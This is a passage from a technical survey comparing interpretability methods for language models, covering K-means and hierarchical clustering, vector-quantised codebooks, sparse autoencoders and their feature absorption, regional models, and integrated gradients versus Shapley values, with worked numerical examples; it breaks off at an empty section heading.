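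Unlike Ward's method, K-means doesn't produce a tree of clusters. A researcher could recover most of the tree by running K-means with 10,000 clusters and then applying Ward's method to the centroids. The centroids form only 50 million pairs, and storing their distances takes less than 1 GB. This would be a variant of the Leaders algorithm whose results don't depend on the order of the data, though they would still depend on the starting centroids.

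### Larger models and phrases

The lower memory use allowed Hawasly and colleagues to cluster activations from the base and chat versions of Llama-2, at five depths from the lookup table to the last layer. The chat version started with lower alignment to parts of speech than the base version and ended with slightly higher alignment, but the difference was not very significant. They suggest, but did not test, that prompting the model to classify words by part of speech would increase alignment.

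At layer 20 of the base version of Llama-2, 27.5% of clusters matched a part of speech. This is far below BERT's 68.3%, but BERT had been trained to label words and Llama-2 had not. Before that training, 29.7% of the clusters in BERT's last layer matched a part of speech, at the more lenient threshold of 90%. The experiment shows that the method is practical for a model as large as Llama-2, but not whether K-means is better than Ward's method there, because Hawasly and colleagues ran only K-means.

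They also clustered phrases of two to five words from a BERT model trained to judge sentiment. In a film review, "more than makes up for it" expresses a judgement that none of its words expresses alone. But a sentence of 20 words contains 70 such phrases, so giving each word and each phrase a vector produces 90 vectors instead of 20. Ward's method would then need about 20 times as much memory.

K-means found many more phrases than Ward's method did, and some clusters contained mostly positive or mostly negative phrases. The number of phrases is a weak measure of quality, because an algorithm that can process more text will return more phrases. Hawasly and colleagues call these results preliminary.

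### Learning a codebook of concepts

K-means as they used it still holds every vector in memory. A method from 2026, vector-quantised latent concepts, avoids this by training a small network on one batch of activations at a time. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, had already used vector quantisation to look for concepts that extend across layers. In the 2026 method, the language model itself stays unchanged, and training proceeds as follows:

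1. An encoder turns each activation $\mathbf{h}$ into a new vector $\mathbf{z}$ by adding a nonlinear correction to a linear projection.
2. The method assigns $\mathbf{z}$ to the nearest of 400 vectors called codes. Together, the codes $\mathbf{e}_1, \dots, \mathbf{e}_{400}$ form the codebook.
3. Each code moves a little towards the average of the vectors assigned to it.
4. Any code that has received no tokens for more than 100 training steps moves to a new place.
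5. A decoder tries to reconstruct the original activation from the code alone, giving $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$.
6. The reconstruction error and the distance between $\mathbf{z}$ and its code form the loss, which training reduces by adjusting the encoder and decoder.

After training, the tokens that share a code form a cluster. The average of their original activations then represents the concept.

The first starting code in the codebook is the encoded token farthest from the overall average, and each later one is the token farthest from its nearest existing code. With the points 0, 1, 4, 5 and 10, whose average is 4, this rule picks 10, then 0, then 5. Assigning each point to the nearest of these gives {0, 1}, {4, 5} and {10}, the best division into three groups. The rule spreads the codes out well but tends to pick outliers.

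For the moving average in step 3, the method keeps a running count $n_k$ and a running sum $\mathbf{s}_k$ for each code. If a batch $B_k$ of $u_k$ vectors goes to code $k$, the update is

$$n_k \leftarrow 0.99\, n_k + 0.01\, u_k, \qquad \mathbf{s}_k \leftarrow 0.99\, \mathbf{s}_k + 0.01 \sum_{\mathbf{z} \in B_k} \mathbf{z}, \qquad \mathbf{e}_k = \frac{\mathbf{s}_k}{n_k}$$

For example, suppose a code at 4 has a running count of 2 and receives the values 5 and 7 from a batch. The count stays at 2, the sum goes from 8 to 8.04, and the code moves to 4.02, which is 1% of the way to the batch's average of 6. A batch's influence halves after about 69 steps.

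If a code receives no tokens, its count and sum shrink by the same factor, so the code stays where it is and could remain unused for the rest of training. To prevent this, the method revives up to two unused codes per step by moving each to an encoded token that is especially far from its assigned code.

The standard loss for this kind of network, with the weight of 0.25 that the developers chose, is

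$$L = \|\mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2 + 0.25\, \|\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{e}_k\|^2$$

The second term keeps the encoder's output close to the chosen code. Choosing the nearest code has no useful gradient because the choice changes abruptly, so networks of this type pass the decoder's gradient straight to the encoder.

The first term is closely related to K-means. The decoder receives only the code, so it gives every token in a cluster the same reconstruction. The reconstruction with the smallest squared error is the average of the cluster's activations, and the total error is then the sum $J$ that K-means minimises. No codebook can therefore achieve a lower reconstruction error than the best K-means solution with the same number of clusters. If a codebook's concepts are better, there must be another reason, such as the encoder's limits on which tokens can share a code, or K-means stopping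 at a poor local minimum. Dimensions with a large variance dominate the reconstruction error too.

### What the codebook costs

The developers measured memory use for samples of 10,000 to 500,000 tokens. The codebook's memory use rose from 1.94 to 2.54 GB, while K-means rose from 1.81 to 17.52 GB. Hierarchical clustering failed beyond 200,000 tokens. They describe the codebook as needing about as much computation overall as K-means.

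These figures imply that K-means needs about 32 kilobytes of memory for each additional token and the codebook about 1.2. The difference matters little in practice at 500,000 tokens, because the 17.5 GB that K-means needs fits easily on the H100 processors the developers used, which typically have 80 GB. If both trends continued, K-means would fill that 80 GB at about 2.4 million tokens. At 5 million tokens, it would need about 160 GB and the codebook about 8 GB.

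The developers did not use the extra capacity when they compared concept quality. They filtered words by frequency in the same way as Yu and colleagues, and the training sets contained only 9,000 to 16,000 texts, so the data was small enough for hierarchical clustering. The results therefore do not show whether a codebook finds better concepts when it has more text.

Mini-batch K-means would also limit memory. It takes a small batch, assigns each vector to the nearest centroid, and moves that centroid towards the vector:

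$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_k \leftarrow \boldsymbol{\mu}_k + \frac{1}{n_k}\,(\mathbf{a} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_k)$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of vectors assigned to the centroid so far, including $\mathbf{a}$. The program only has to keep the current batch and the centroids in memory. For a batch of 10,000 BERT activations and 600 centroids, this takes about 33 MB, however long the text is.

Neither study reports a test of mini-batch K-means. Hawasly and colleagues used the standard version of K-means from a common software library, and the steep rise in memory in the 2026 comparison shows that K-means kept all the vectors there too. The missing test is a serious gap because the mini-batch update is almost the same as the codebook's moving average. The low memory use comes from working in batches, so the encoder and decoder are worth training only if they produce better concepts than mini-batch K-means.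 Reviving unused codes could be an advantage, given the trouble Rumbelow had with moving averages, but the same step could be added to mini-batch K-means.

### Whether K-means loses quality

Hawasly and colleagues conclude that K-means roughly preserves the quality of hierarchical clusters, and their figures mostly show an improvement. One motivation for the codebook method is the concern that K-means may give less coherent concepts. The two studies can both be right because they measured different things in different settings.

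| | Hawasly and colleagues | Codebook study |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | BERT, RoBERTa, XLM-R | BERT, RoBERTa, Llama, Qwen |
| Task | Labelling words | Classifying film reviews, toxic comments and news |
| Clusters | 600 | 400 |
| Measure of quality | Match with linguistic labels | Effect on predictions; rankings by language models |

Alignment with parts of speech is weak evidence that a cluster has a common theme. A cluster of unrelated nouns, such as "bishop", "gravel" and "invoice", matches the noun label perfectly, but a reader would struggle to name it more precisely. K-means could therefore score well on alignment and still mix topics. K-means also did well on semantic tags, which are a somewhat better check but are still broad categories.

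The codebook study does not show a consistent loss either. Language models ranked the K-means concepts best in only one of 12 combinations of model and dataset. But in most of the 12, removing those concepts changed predictions about as often as removing those from hierarchical clustering. The clearest exception was BERT on news topics, where K-means did far worse.

To settle the question, researchers would have to run both algorithms on the same activations with the same $K$ and apply both kinds of measure. They should include a language model that was not trained on the labels, because irregular clusters are most likely to cause problems for K-means there. People could then try to pick out a word that does not belong in a cluster, which would test coherence more directly than alignment does.

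## One cluster per token or several features per token

One of BERT's clusters contains German footballers' first names at the start of a sentence. Each token in it has several properties, but the cluster represents only their combination. A sparse autoencoder can instead give the token a separate feature for each property, and each feature can also be active on other tokens.

### Two models of an activation

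K-means replaces an activation $\mathbf{a}$ with the centroid of its cluster, so $\mathbf{a} \approx \boldsymbol{\mu}_k$. A sparse autoencoder approximates it by a weighted sum:

$$\mathbf{a} \approx \hat{\mathbf{a}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} z_j \mathbf{d}_j, \qquad z_j \geq 0$$

The bias $\mathbf{b}$ is the same for all tokens. The directions $\mathbf{d}_1, \dots, \mathbf{d}_M$ form the dictionary, and the weight $z_j$ measures how strongly feature $j$ is active on this token. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the activation has dimensions, but only a few weights are above zero for any one token.

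An encoder computes the weights by multiplying the activation by a matrix, adding a constant to each result and setting negative values to zero. A decoder then computes the sum. Training adjusts both to bring the sum closer to the original activation. *Position* (2025), a paper that recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts, describes two ways of keeping most weights at zero. One is to keep only the largest few weights for each token (TopK). The other is to add a penalty on the weights to the squared error:

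$$L = \|\mathbf{a} - \hat{\mathbf{a}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The directions need a fixed length, say 1, because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by making the weights smaller and the directions longer. The penalty also shrinks the weights. If a token lies exactly on one direction with a true weight of $w$, the loss is lowest at $z = w - \lambda/2$, or at $z = 0$ if $w - \lambda/2$ is negative. With $\lambda = 1$, true weights of 4, 2 and 0.3 become 3.5, 1.5 and 0.

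### K-means as a special case

Suppose a sparse autoencoder has no bias and may use only one feature per token, with its weight fixed at 1. The sum then reduces to a single vector $\mathbf{d}_j$, whose length must be unconstrained. The error is lowest if each token uses the nearest vector and each vector is the average of the tokens that use it. These are the two steps of K-means, and the total error is $J$.

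Even the encoder has the right form, because finding the nearest centroid is the same as finding the highest value of

$$\mathbf{a} \cdot \boldsymbol{\mu}_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\boldsymbol{\mu}_k\|^2$$

This is a matrix multiplication plus a constant for each cluster. The encoder then only has to set the highest value to 1 and the others to 0.

Even with one feature per token, letting its weight vary changes the groups. With two clusters and the points (1, 0), (9, 0) and (0, 5), K-means puts (1, 0) and (0, 5) together, for a total squared error of 13. Grouping (1, 0) with (9, 0) instead would give an error of 32. One feature per token with a free weight reproduces all three points exactly, using one direction for (1, 0) and (9, 0) and another for (0, 5). K-means groups activations that are close together, while a free weight groups activations that point the same way from the bias. The second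 grouping makes more sense if the length of an activation reflects how strongly a concept is present.

### Three attributes with ten values each

The larger difference comes from allowing several features at once. Suppose an activation is the sum of three vectors, one for a word's topic, one for its tone and one for its grammatical role. Each attribute has ten possible values and varies independently of the others:

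$$\mathbf{a} = \mathbf{u}_{\text{topic}} + \mathbf{v}_{\text{tone}} + \mathbf{w}_{\text{role}}$$

Three attributes with ten values each give 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. Each combination is at a different point, so K-means needs 1,000 clusters to represent them all without error. A sparse autoencoder needs only 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 directions, with three active per token. A fourth attribute with ten values would raise the numbers to 10,000 clusters and 40 directions.

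If the three attributes contribute equally to the variance, ten clusters that follow topic alone explain one third of it, and a hundred that follow topic and tone explain two thirds. Using a separate cluster for each combination of all three also leaves fewer examples in each cluster. If the 210,000 tokens in the BERT study were spread evenly, each combination would have 210 examples, while each value of a single attribute would have 21,000. A researcher interested in sarcasm would have to recognise it in 100 separate clusters.

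But the example favours the autoencoder because it assumes that the attributes are independent and that their contributions add up. In real text, many combinations never occur, and if only 40 of the 1,000 occurred, 40 clusters would be enough. The contributions may also not add up. For instance, if the model represents sarcasm about politics differently from sarcasm about food, the autoencoder would need extra directions for particular combinations.

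A region can also represent some concepts better than a direction can. A feature is active when the activation extends far enough along a direction, so it divides the space in two. If a model arranged quantities along a line from small to large, a cluster in the middle could separate the medium ones from the rest, but no single threshold could. A concept may also form a curve or a surface, which an autoencoder has to split into many directions without recording that they belong together.

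### Feature splitting and absorption

A sparse autoencoder has no $K$, but the researcher must choose the dictionary's size. A single feature in a smaller dictionary often corresponds to a group of features in a larger one, which is called feature splitting. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) describes the reverse process, in which features for JavaScript and Python combine into one for programming.

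The penalty on the weights is one reason features split. In the example with three attributes, suppose the three vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. Representing a token then takes three features with a weight of 1 each, which adds 3 to the sum of weights. If the dictionary had a separate direction for the token's exact combination, it would take one feature with a weight of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. Both dictionaries reproduce the activation equally well, so the penalty favours the one with 1,000 directions if there is room for it. The autoencoder's use of fewer directions in the counting example therefore depends on the dictionary being too small to list every combination.

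*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes an autoencoder with a very small dictionary as a clustering method for sentences. The researchers deliberately use the dictionary size to set how many kinds of reasoning step they expect to find, just as they would use the number of clusters, $K$. With a large dictionary, each feature may apply to very little text. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) reports more autoencoder features than codebook concepts in the last layer of a Qwen model, but the features were rarely active on the test examples.

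In principle, an autoencoder can keep a general feature active alongside a specific one, which K-means can't do. Absorption undermines this advantage. Suppose that the activation for most animals is $\mathbf{p}$ and the activation for dogs is $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$, where $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ have length 1 and are at right angles. Two dictionaries reproduce both activations:

| Dictionary | Features active on "dog" | Sum of weights |
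|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ | "animal" and "dog" | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| $\mathbf{p}$ and $(\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c})/\sqrt{2}$ | "dog" only | $\sqrt{2}$ ≈ 1.41 |

The penalty favours the second dictionary, in which the dog feature has absorbed the animal feature's contribution. The animal feature is active on every animal except dogs. If dogs make up 20% of the animals in the text, its precision is still 100% but its recall is only 80%. A person who reads its strongest examples would label it "animals" with no reason to suspect an exception. A limit on the number of active features creates similar pressure, because leaving the animal feature inactive on dogs lets another feature represent something else about the sentence.

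K-means with two clusters would also divide these tokens into dogs and other animals. But a reader knows that K-means puts each token in only one cluster, whereas they might reasonably expect an autoencoder's animal feature to cover all animals.

### Detecting labelled concepts

Goldberg and colleagues tested all of these vectors on the same task, deciding whether a text or image contains a labelled concept. The texts were 8,868 school essays labelled for counterclaims and rebuttals, 2,232 customer reviews of an operating system labelled by topic, and 5,427 Reddit comments labelled by emotion. GPT-4o had added neutral sentences around the emotional part of the comments.

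For each concept, Goldberg and colleagues computed the dot product of every token's activation with a concept vector and compared the highest value with a threshold tuned on validation data. The vector was a K-means centroid, the weights of a linear separator trained on labelled examples, or an autoencoder feature. For each concept, they kept the autoencoder feature that did best on validation data, as they did with the clusters. The F1 scores, averaged over concepts by frequency, were:

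| Data | Model for the first two methods | Linear separator | K-means | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | Llama | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| | Qwen | 0.59 | 0.53 | |
| Customer reviews | Llama | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| | Qwen | 0.70 | 0.67 | |
| Reddit comments | Llama | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| | Qwen | 0.47 | 0.45 | |
| Everyday scenes | CLIP | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Surface materials | CLIP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
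| Objects and their parts | CLIP | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

K-means came close to the supervised separators on most of the text data. With Llama, it beat the average activation of the labelled examples on all three text datasets, scoring 0.68 against 0.53 on the reviews, for example. This may be because a labelled concept has several variants and the average falls between them, whereas the best of 1,000 clusters can match the most distinctive variant.

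The autoencoders did worse in most rows, but the comparison was not fair to them. Training autoencoders takes a lot of compute, so Goldberg and colleagues used existing ones. For text, these came from Gemma, a different model from the two used for clustering. For images, the autoencoder came from the same model, CLIP, but from a single late layer, while K-means and the separators could use the best of six depths for each concept. K-means also learned its centroids from the training part of each dataset. A fair test would train the autoencoders and K-means on the same activations.

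The test also gives little evidence about regions as opposed to directions, because Goldberg and colleagues used each centroid as a direction and ignored which tokens belonged to the cluster. This could still detect concepts well because one strongly matching token in a text is enough. But most tokens of a concept don't match strongly, so a vector can detect a concept reliably and still miss most of its tokens. In the surface-materials images, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens inside a labelled region scored above the cutoff for the top 2% of tokens from images without the concept.

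### How much of the variance K-means explains

If activations really are sums of several features, an autoencoder should reproduce them much better than K-means does. An informal experiment posted on an online forum tested this on Pythia-70M, a small language model with activations of 512 numbers. It compared K-means with published autoencoders that had about 4,000 or 16,000 features, using the same numbers of clusters. The measure was the share of variance explained:

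$$1 - \frac{\sum_i \|\mathbf{a}_i - \hat{\mathbf{a}}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|\mathbf{a}_i - \bar{\mathbf{a}}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ is the average activation. The first version of the results looked like a serious problem for autoencoders. K-means explained up to 90% of the variance, and only autoencoders with more than 100 active features per token matched it.

Readers then found two mistakes. The first was that the code did not subtract the average activation in the denominator, which can greatly inflate the score. For example, if the variance is 1, the error is 0.3 and the squared length of the average is 9, the score should be 70% but comes out as 97%. Correcting this made little difference here. The second mistake, which mattered more, was that the experiment used a different definition of explained variance from the published autoencoder scores.

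When variance explained was defined the same way for both methods, K-means explained 72% to 87%. Basic autoencoders explained about as much, and better ones often exceed 90%. A reader's quick replication on GPT-2 gave about 87% for K-means with 3,072 clusters and 95% for an autoencoder with 32 active features. The experimenter concluded that the corrected result was evidence neither for nor against autoencoders.

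I agree with that conclusion, because the measure can't distinguish between the two models of an activation. K-means assigns each token to one of 16,000 clusters, whereas the autoencoder in the replication chooses 32 features and gives each a weight. The autoencoder should have some advantage even if activations have no additive structure. A high score for K-means also doesn't show that the activations form natural groups. In a tentative check that the experimenter had not verified, K-means explained 70% to 85% of the variance in random data.

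### Soft membership in curved regions

Several newer methods relax the rule of one centroid per token without adopting a single dictionary of directions. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) assume only that a concept is a dense region, which may be curved. They took 100,000 tokens from English Wikipedia text and scaled each activation to length 1. They then compressed the activations to 50 dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbours close together, and used HDBSCAN to group them into clusters of at least 50 tokens. Each token gets a degree of membership between 0 and 1 in every cluster. These degrees can add up to less than 1, and the remainder represents noise or uncertainty.

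Across nine models and all their layers, the median share of tokens assigned to a cluster was 45%. It fell from about 65% in early layers to 40% in late ones. The median score for how well dense regions separate was 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1, and this score was also better in early layers. But the compression distorted distances most in early layers, with a normalised error of 10 to 12, compared with 3 to 4 in later layers. The clusters in early layers may therefore look good partly because of the compression.

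Specht and colleagues used the memberships to compare layers and models. If $\mathbf{m}_i$ lists token $i$'s memberships, the similarity of two tokens is

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_c |m_{ic} - m_{jc}|$$

For memberships of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5), this gives 0.8. Two layers are alike if the same pairs of tokens are similar in both. Specht and colleagues checked whether the layer most like a given one was directly next to it, and found that it was for 99.7% of layers. Older measures did about as well, at 98% to 100%, but the new one distinguished neighbouring layers from distant ones more sharply. One weakness is that two tokens that belong to no cluster get a similarity of 1, as if they shared a concept. That could matter when over half of the tokens are unassigned.

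Soft membership helps with tokens on the border between two regions, but the example with three attributes would still need 1,000 regions, because being half in each of two clusters is different from fully having two properties at once. Specht and colleagues also didn't test whether the regions affect predictions.

### Sums of neuron groups

Shafran, Geiger and Geva keep the additive model but build their features from the language model's own neurons. Each layer contains an MLP, a block that processes every token separately. It first computes a few thousand numbers, called neuron activations, and then uses them as weights in a sum of fixed vectors. The researchers collect the neuron activations of $n$ tokens in a matrix $A$ and look for two smaller matrices whose product is close to it:

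$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \geq 0$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, defined as a group of neurons that are active together. Each column of $Y$ gives how much of each feature a token contains. These amounts can't be negative, so features can't cancel each other by subtraction. The entries of $Z$ may be negative, which is why the method is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation. If each column of $Y$ had to contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the method would be K-means.

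The algorithm alternates between improving $Z$ and $Y$. It keeps only the largest entries in each column of $Z$, so that each feature involves few neurons. $Y$ records which tokens contain each feature, so a researcher can look up a feature's examples directly.

Shafran and colleagues extracted 100 to 400 features from layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2. GPT-4o-mini described each feature from its strongest examples. A language model then wrote five sentences that matched the description and five neutral ones. More than 75% of the features responded more strongly to the matching sentences. A feature with an unrelated description would probably do so about half the time, so this is a modest success. The features did about as well as those of large public autoencoders and better than those of autoencoders of the same size trained on the same data. But the small autoencoders were hard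 to train, and Shafran and colleagues think more tuning could improve them.

They also amplified single features while the model generated text, to see whether the text moved towards the described concept without losing fluency. Their features did better on this test than both the autoencoders' features and directions computed from labelled examples.

Features can show which neurons related concepts share. The features for the days of the week have a core set of neurons in common, and each day also has neurons of its own. K-means could put the days in one cluster or in seven, but its centroids would not show which neurons the days share. The method that finds the features still requires the researcher to choose how many to find, and applying it repeatedly produces a hierarchy in which the researcher also has to choose a level.

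### Regions with their own directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, combine clusters with directions. They use a mixture of factor analysers, which assumes that activations fall into $K$ regions and vary along a few directions within each:

$$\mathbf{a} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_k + W_k \mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}_k$ is the centre of region $k$, the columns of $W_k$ are its local directions, $\mathbf{z}$ holds the token's coordinates along them, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is random noise. For example, BERT's activations for the verb "die" vary with the number of people dying.

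A token can belong to several regions with different probabilities. These probabilities depend on how much each region varies in each direction, so a high-variance dimension doesn't dominate as it does in K-means. Without local directions, and with small and equal noise in every dimension, the method reduces to K-means.

In the example with three attributes, ten regions could represent the topics, and local directions within each region could represent tone and grammatical role. Ten values that are equally far from one another span nine dimensions, so each region would need 18 local directions for the two attributes. With only ten available, the method would need 100 regions, one for each combination of topic and tone, with nine directions in each for grammatical role. This is far fewer than 1,000 clusters, but every region has to represent the same differences in role separately.

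The researchers trained the method on 100 million activations from two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and ten local directions per region. They initialised the region centres with K-means centroids. One region in Llama covered film genres, and its local directions separated fantasy, television series and detective stories. Another contained the word "National", with directions for sports leagues and political bodies. When there were more regions, a larger share were narrow, like the "National" region, especially in Gemma.

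Choosing the number of regions remains a problem. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to judge whether 670 regions, taken from the versions with 8,000, shared a theme with their three nearest neighbours. At least one neighbour shared the theme in 61% of cases, and all three did in 20%. A concept such as emotions was spread over separate regions for happiness, surprise and so on. Adding regions also did not consistently improve results when the researchers used the regions' centres to steer the model's writing.

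Shafran and colleagues compared how much of each decomposition people can interpret, weighting each part by its length. Their method scored 0.96 and autoencoders scored 0.29, but the measure favours their method, which splits an activation into only two parts, a centre and a local offset. The centre includes the average that all activations share, so it is long and gets a large weight. An autoencoder can put that average into its bias, which the score leaves out. The criteria for "interpretable" also differed between the methods.

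A benchmark that intervenes in the model gives better evidence. Researchers change the part of an activation that a method assigns to some variable, such as the continent of a city, and check whether the model's answer changes as it should. They use labelled data to select the relevant regions and directions. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model | Variable | Sparse autoencoder | Regions with local directions | Best supervised method |
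|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| | Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| | Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| | Position of the answer | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| | Language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| | Country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| | Position of the answer | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The regional method beat the autoencoders in all eight rows. Part of the gap may come from the data, because Shafran and colleagues trained the regional method on the benchmark's own training examples and took the other methods' scores from an earlier paper. Principal component analysis, a much older method, did better than the regional method on the position of the answer in Llama, at 74.3%.

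They then repeated the test on Gemma using only the centres. Accuracy hardly changed for continent (86%), language (64%) and country (59%), but it fell from 80% to 39% for the position of the answer in a multiple-choice question. So in Gemma, knowing an activation's region is enough to change which continent the model assigns to a city. The model's choice of answer option depends largely on differences within regions, which plain clustering discards when it replaces each token's activation with the centre of its region.

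## What token attribution computes and what it leaves out

Token attribution divides one prediction, such as the probability that a review is favourable, among the tokens of one text, whereas clusters, features and regions come from many texts. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are two of the best-known attribution methods.

### Integrated gradients

The gradient of an output shows how fast the output changes when one input number changes slightly. It can miss an important input if the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although $x$ is the only thing that raised the output.

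Integrated gradients, their solution, compares the input $\mathbf{x}$ with a baseline $\mathbf{x}'$, a neutral input that stands for the absence of any signal. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies it by the distance covered. For an output $F$, the score of the $i$-th input number is

$$\text{IG}_i(\mathbf{x}) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\mathbf{x}' + \alpha(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

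In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

For a language model, the input numbers are the vectors from the lookup table, and a token's score is usually the sum of the scores of its vector's numbers. The baseline is often a vector of zeros for every token. The scores always add up to the change in output, a property called completeness:

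$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(\mathbf{x}) = F(\mathbf{x}) - F(\mathbf{x}')$$

If the output is 0.9 for a favourable review and 0.5 for the baseline, the scores sum to 0.4. Integrated gradients is also linear, so an input's score for the sum of two functions is the sum of its scores for each function. The method gives a score of zero to any input that the function doesn't depend on.

Programs approximate the integral by averaging over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness provides a check, because if the total is far off, the program used too few points.

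### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. To apply them to text, start from the baseline, add the tokens one at a time, and record how much the output changes when each one arrives. A token's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. With $d$ tokens in a set $N$, and $v(S)$ for the output when only the tokens in $S$ are present, this is

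$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Shapley values are also complete and linear, but they add tokens one at a time, whereas integrated gradients scales them all up together. This can change the result. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ the whole score of 1, because $x_1$ is the smaller number along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley values are 1/2 each. The paper calls a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

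A text of 20 tokens has about a million subsets, so SHAP, a popular method, normally estimates Shapley values from a sample of those subsets. Computing Shapley values requires only the model's outputs, so they can be used when a company gives no access to gradients.

The researcher also has to decide what it means for a token to be absent. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes one version that uses the values of a fixed baseline and another that draws the baseline at random from a distribution. A third version takes the average output over all texts that contain the tokens in $S$. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a text contains "Francisco" and 0 otherwise, and that 80% of texts with "San" also contain "Francisco", which is otherwise very rare. Under the third version, $v$ is about 0 for no tokens, 0.8 for "San" alone, and 1 whenever "Francisco" is present. "San" therefore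 gets (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4, although it has no effect on the model's output.

### "Not good"

Let $n$ and $g$ equal 1 when "not" and "good" are present and 0 when they are absent, and let a simple sentiment model have the output

$$f(n, g) = g - 2ng$$

The output is 1 for "good", −1 for "not good", and 0 for "not" alone or for neither word. With neither word as the baseline, there are two orders in which to add them:

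| Order | Contribution of "not" | Contribution of "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | 0 | −1 |
| "good", then "not" | −2 | 1 |
| Average | −1 | 0 |

Integrated gradients gives the same scores. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both variables equal $\alpha$, so

$$\text{IG}_{\text{not}} = \int_0^1 -2\alpha \, d\alpha = -1, \qquad \text{IG}_{\text{good}} = \int_0^1 (1 - 2\alpha)\, d\alpha = 0$$

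Approximating the integral with 20 points, using the gradient at the end of each step, gives scores of −1.05 and −0.05. They add up to −1.10, an error of 10%, so a user who checks the sum would know to use more points.

Both methods split the interaction term, $-2ng$, equally between the two words, so "good" gets 1 from the first term and −1 from its half of the interaction. It therefore scores 0, even though removing it changes the output from −1 to 0. The equal split is a convention, and nothing in the model's behaviour shows that half of a negation's effect should be credited to the word it negates.

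A model that outputs $-n$ ignores "good" but gets the same scores for "not good". Deleting "not" shows the difference, because the first model then outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

Integrated gradients can also give a word different scores in two models that produce the same output on every real text. Changing the output formula to $g - 2n^2g$ doesn't change the output for any combination of words, since the squares of 0 and 1 are 0 and 1. The Shapley values stay at −1 and 0, but integrated gradients gives −4/3 to "not" and 1/3 to "good". The scores change because integrated gradients uses the model's response to partly present words, which no text can contain.

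### Other baselines

Changing the baseline changes what the scores explain. For the original formula, both methods give these results:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Change to explain | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither word | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| "good" | 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| "not" | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both words half present | 0 | −1 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

With "good" as the baseline, the scores attribute the drop in output from "good" to "not good" entirely to the added word, "not". With "not" as the baseline, they attribute the change in output entirely to "good". Each row is correct for its own comparison, but a reader can't tell from the scores alone which baseline was used.

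Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to pick a baseline that has an output near zero and conveys a complete absence of signal. An output near zero isn't enough, because three of the four baselines above have an output of exactly 0 and each gives a different set of scores. For text, they found that zero vectors work well, which they say is because unimportant words tend to end up with short vectors during training. They acknowledge that a text of zero vectors is not a valid input.

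*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) studies counterfactual baselines for medical data, such as what a patient's data would look like without the disease. It proves that, for a sufficiently smooth model, the upper bound on attribution error is lower when the baseline is closer to the true counterfactual. For a review, the counterfactual might be the same sentence with the opposite verdict, which makes the comparison explicit, but someone has to write that sentence.

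### What attribution does well

Attribution scores refer to words the reader can see in the input. Integrated gradients requires no corpus, no choice of $K$, and no interpretation of what the members of a cluster have in common. Shapley values require other texts only if a token's absence is defined using an average over texts.

Anyone with access to the model can also use the scores to choose edits to try. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a model that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. "How many" got high scores for numerical answers, as it should. But in a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, the name "charles" contributed to the prediction that the answer was yes or no. A developer could test this by replacing the name.

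### What a score leaves out

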